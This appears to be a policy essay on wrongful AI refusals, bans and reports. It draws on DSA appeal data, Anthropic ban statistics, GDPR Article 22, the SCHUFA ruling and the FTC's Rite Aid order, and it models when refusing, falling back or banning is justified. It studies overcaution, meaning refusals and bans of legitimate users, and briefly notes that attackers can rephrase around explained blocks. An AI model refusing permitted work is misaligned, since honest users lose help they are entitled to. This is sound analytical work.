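Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a company that removes a user's post or suspends an account must tell the user which facts and rule it relied on, and whether it used automation. Article 20 lets users of all but the smallest platforms complain to the company free of charge, and the company can't leave the answer entirely to software. If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets users go to an independent body that an EU country has certified.

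By February 2026, users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Many of the users who won reversals would presumably have stayed blocked without a way to complain.

The independent bodies work less well, especially for people who lose an account. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about six social media services, including Facebook and TikTok. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, records more than 14,000 requests from users to review account suspensions. Over 5,000 were within the centre's remit, but the platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in about a third of those.

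When a platform sends nothing, Appeals Centre Europe usually rules for the user by default. These rulings made up 72% of its decisions, but they may have no effect because platforms don't have to comply. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok handled nearly 90% of cases as recommended by User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, while Meta did so in only about 13%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which benefits from a busier appeals system, but Meta's low figure does little to promote it.

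Platforms pay for these reviews, which gives them a small incentive to avoid disputes. But they generally pay even when they win, so the fee encourages them to reduce complaints more than to make correct decisions. Fiala and Husovec's design makes the loser pay, which targets mistakes better but might deter users with little money.

A chatbot user can't count on these protections. Anthropic accepts that some of its services fall under the Act, but it is unclear whether a private chat counts as a post on a platform, and Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take cases about chatbots. The centre also excludes disputes over child sexual abuse material, so a European father in the same position as Mark, whom Google banned over medical photographs of his son, could not use it to contest the accusation.

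American credit law offers a simpler model for notices. A lender that turns down an applicant must generally tell her within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. If a credit report played a part, the lender must also name the agency that supplied it, so that she can find and dispute errors. An AI provider could tell a banned user which conversation led to the ban and which rule it broke. The recruiter who thinks OpenAI banned him over security testers' CVs could then explain the CVs instead of guessing at the reason.

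### Who appeals?

Few banned Claude users appeal. The table combines successive Anthropic reports with the company's appeal figure for late 2025, as reproduced by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI accounts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
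| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold, while the bans that Anthropic reversed rose about 25-fold, from 1,700 to 42,000. Reversals may have grown faster because reviews became fairer, in which case many people who lost their appeals in 2025 may have deserved to win. Another possibility is that bans became less accurate, which would mean that many more people now need to appeal and most are not doing so.

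Some obstacles to appealing are practical. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, a user must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, which is hard for someone who has lost the email address or phone number that receives the security code. Appeals Centre Europe offers its forms in seven of the EU's 24 official languages. A Romanian can dispute a decision about a Romanian post but has to explain the dispute in another language.

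Differences in who appeals can make unequal screening worse. Suppose a filter wrongly bans 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group 40% appeal, in the second 10%, and half of all appeals succeed. The first group gets 200 accounts back and the second gets 50. If the provider then retrains the filter on these corrected mistakes, it will have four times as many examples from the first group, so the filter may improve mainly for the people who were already more likely to appeal.

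A provider can also review a random sample of bans that nobody has contested. If 5% of the sampled bans are wrong, the provider can estimate how many innocent people remain banned and look for others with similar accounts. This would cost far less than reviewing every ban, and it would help people who don't know they can complain.

### Limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if a law permits them. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

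Companies could easily avoid this rule if one firm produced a score and another formally made the decision. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, considered such a case after a German woman failed to get a loan. SCHUFA, a credit agency, had given the lender a poor assessment of her. It told her the score but not the details of the calculation, and it argued that lenders made the actual decisions. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

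The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the lender's formal choice made little difference.

The same reasoning might apply when an outside company's age or identity check determines whether a provider lets someone in. It might also apply to a provider's own misuse score, if a reviewer with thirty seconds per case confirms nearly every proposed ban. But the judgment concerned two separate companies. It was also the court's first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes, so it is uncertain how far the reasoning extends. Refusing to answer one question is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but closing an account that holds years of a freelancer's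 work might be.

Article 22 also tightly restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about a person's health. A provider that automatically banned people for mentioning depression would struggle to justify it, even if its classifier found a weak statistical link with violence.

Human review doesn't guarantee a correct result, as Mark's case showed. A reviewer needs the context, enough time and permission to overturn the automated flag. Without these, a right to human review won't protect the user, because the reviewer will make the same mistake as the machine.

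### Rite Aid and consumer law

The clearest American action against a company for false positives concerned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Its cameras compared shoppers' faces with a list of tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC's complaint (2023) alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Within five days, it matched shoppers in more than 130 stores to the same person. Staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

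The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had never tested the system's accuracy. Low-confidence matches were more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, but the alerts generally didn't show staff the confidence scores. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not.

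Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned it from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The order also required Rite Aid to test any other automated biometric security system before using it on customers and every year afterwards, in realistic conditions and with the consent of the people tested. The tests had to check for differences in error rates by race, sex, age and disability. Rite Aid couldn't use a system without good evidence that it was likely to be accurate.

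The order also required Rite Aid to give customers written notice before or when it took any action that could harm their finances, bodies or reputations, unless safety concerns made that impossible. The company had to investigate each complaint and work out whether the system had made a mistake.

The FTC's order against Rite Aid is close to what a wrongly banned AI user would want. The FTC relied on its power to stop unfair business practices, so it didn't have to prove that Rite Aid meant to discriminate, and shoppers didn't have to pay for lawyers or obtain secret error rates themselves. But the order binds only Rite Aid, covers biometric systems rather than text filters, and gave the shoppers no money. A regulator can bring only a few such cases, and whether it brings any against AI providers may depend on who runs it.

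### Publishing error rates by language and group

Other companies could adopt the testing rules in the Rite Aid order without waiting for a lawsuit. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation in each official EU language. An equivalent rule could require AI providers to publish false positive rates for refusals, bans and reports, along with the rates at which their filters miss harm. The results for Hindi showed that false positive rates can be misleading without those miss rates.

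Such a test needs about 12,000 harmless messages in each language to reliably tell a false positive rate of 0.4% from one of 0.2%. That is five times as many as Kim and colleagues used for each dialect of English, but a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Outside auditors should choose the sample and check the labels, so that a provider can't lower its rate by redefining a false positive.

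A provider can see what language a user writes in, but usually not the user's race or disability. To compare error rates across these groups directly, it would have to ask users or guess. Many people with schizophrenia would reasonably refuse to disclose it to a company that screens them for danger. Their answers could leak, and police or a hostile government could demand them. Guessing from names or writing style would create the same kind of sensitive record, with more mistakes.

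Providers can learn a lot without such a list. They can test their own ban and report systems, which outsiders can't reach, with pairs of invented accounts that differ only in a dialect or a stated disability, as Yildirim did with chatbots' refusals. No real user would lose an account. For evidence about real people, an independent researcher could recruit volunteers, keep their personal details private and give the company only the error rate for each group. Rare disabilities would still be hard to study, because a rate based on forty volunteers is unreliable and might identify some of them.

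Publication doesn't compensate anyone, and companies may respond by improving what the table measures and neglecting everything else. But it would give regulators, journalists and business customers information they could act on, and give courts a better idea of what a careful provider can achieve.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can fall back to a weaker model instead of giving a full answer or refusing. Suppose the fallback costs an honest user $2 and prevents 80% of the harm from misuse, while a refusal costs her $20 and prevents all of it. As before, misuse does $2 million of harm. The table shows the best response for society, with and without the fallback.

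| Chance of misuse | If the provider can only answer or refuse | If it can also fall back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 800,000 | Full answer | Full answer |
| 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Full answer | Fallback |
| 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 22,000 | Refusal | Fallback |
| Above about 1 in 22,000 | Refusal | Refusal |

People in the third row gain because they get a weaker answer instead of none, while people in the second row lose a little because a mild precaution is worth taking against smaller risks. A milder response can therefore increase the number of false positives while reducing the total harm they do. A provider should publish figures for each kind of response, since a single total could rise even when the harm falls.

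Asking the user a question can be even less of a burden than a fallback. If a chatbot asks a nurse why she wants to know about a poison, she can explain that a patient has swallowed it. An attacker can lie, so an answer shouldn't be enough to get help with anything very dangerous, but for most requests the provider will make a better decision with an answer than by guessing.

Bans and reports need stronger evidence because they harm an innocent person far more. By the earlier arithmetic, a report that risks weeks in custody makes sense only if the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 20. Rite Aid also had a range of responses, from observing a shopper to calling 911. But FTC investigators found that the instruction depended on why the person was on the list, so someone who merely resembled a violent suspect could get the most severe response on the weakest match. A provider has to consider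 both how serious the suspected crime is and how likely it is to have the right person.

The law can undermine graduated responses to suspected misuse. Huang argues that if filing reports is expensive and the penalty for missing one is severe, firms may drop suspicious customers. A legal duty to report threats could therefore increase bans as well as reports, unless it let providers monitor doubtful cases for longer.

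### Do openness and leniency help attackers?

Rules that reduce wrongful flags can also help people who misuse the system. If a provider says exactly which words triggered a block, an attacker can change those words and try again, perhaps hundreds of times in an hour. A temporary pause gives a dangerous user another chance, and attackers might learn from a published false positive rate which languages the filter hardly checks.

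The risk of explaining a decision to the user depends on how easily an attacker can use the explanation. The risk is serious for instant blocks on hacking or biology questions, so it makes sense to give only a general category there. A person banned after months of use gets much less help from seeing the conversation that led to the ban, because he already knows what he wrote. Telling an asylum seeker that a provider rejected her temporary ID doesn't help attackers. Providers can also give secret details to an independent reviewer who doesn't show them to the user.

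A rule that providers must give their reasons needs an exception for safety, as in Britain's rules on closing bank accounts, but companies will be tempted to use it routinely. A provider that withholds its reasons should have to record why, and an outsider should check a sample of those records. The exception could also have a time limit, because a provider might have a good reason to keep quiet for a month while the police investigate, but would rarely need to do so indefinitely.

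### Who should pay when the risk is catastrophic?

If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and an answer is worth $20, a provider should refuse whenever the chance of causing one is above about 1 in 500 billion. The provider should delay even an answer worth $1 million to a drug company if the chance is above 1 in 10 million. Nobody can estimate risks this small accurately. The argument for blocking many innocent biologists is still strong, but it doesn't extend to novelists.

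Blocking someone can be justified even if making her bear the loss is not. Governments often pay farmers for healthy animals slaughtered to stop an epidemic, even though the slaughter is justified. Everyone benefits from the precaution, so it seems unfair for a few people to bear the loss. A virologist blocked by a misuse filter while doing legitimate work is in a similar position.

Her claim may be weaker than the farmer's, however, because he loses animals he already owned, while she is denied a tool that did not exist a year earlier. Few people think a company owes the public access to everything it invents. Her claim is stronger if she has paid for the tool or if her competitors can use it. A banned user who loses his own files has a stronger claim still, as does an innocent man who spends weeks in custody after a report.

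Making the provider pay for each blocked biologist would also encourage it to block too little. In the earlier example, the provider could pay for at most 2% of the damage from such a disaster. If it captures a quarter of the benefit from legitimate answers, liability alone would lead it to block once the risk of disaster reached about 1 in 40 billion, which is already too lenient. If it also had to pay the biologists' remaining losses, it would block only once the risk reached 1 in 10 billion.

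The money for compensation should therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on how many people the provider blocks, such as taxes or a levy on all large providers' revenue. Much of the compensation could take forms other than cash. A provider could refund subscriptions that scientists bought for work the filter blocks, and a public fund could pay for vetting so that a researcher at a small college can apply for trusted access on the same terms as a drug company.
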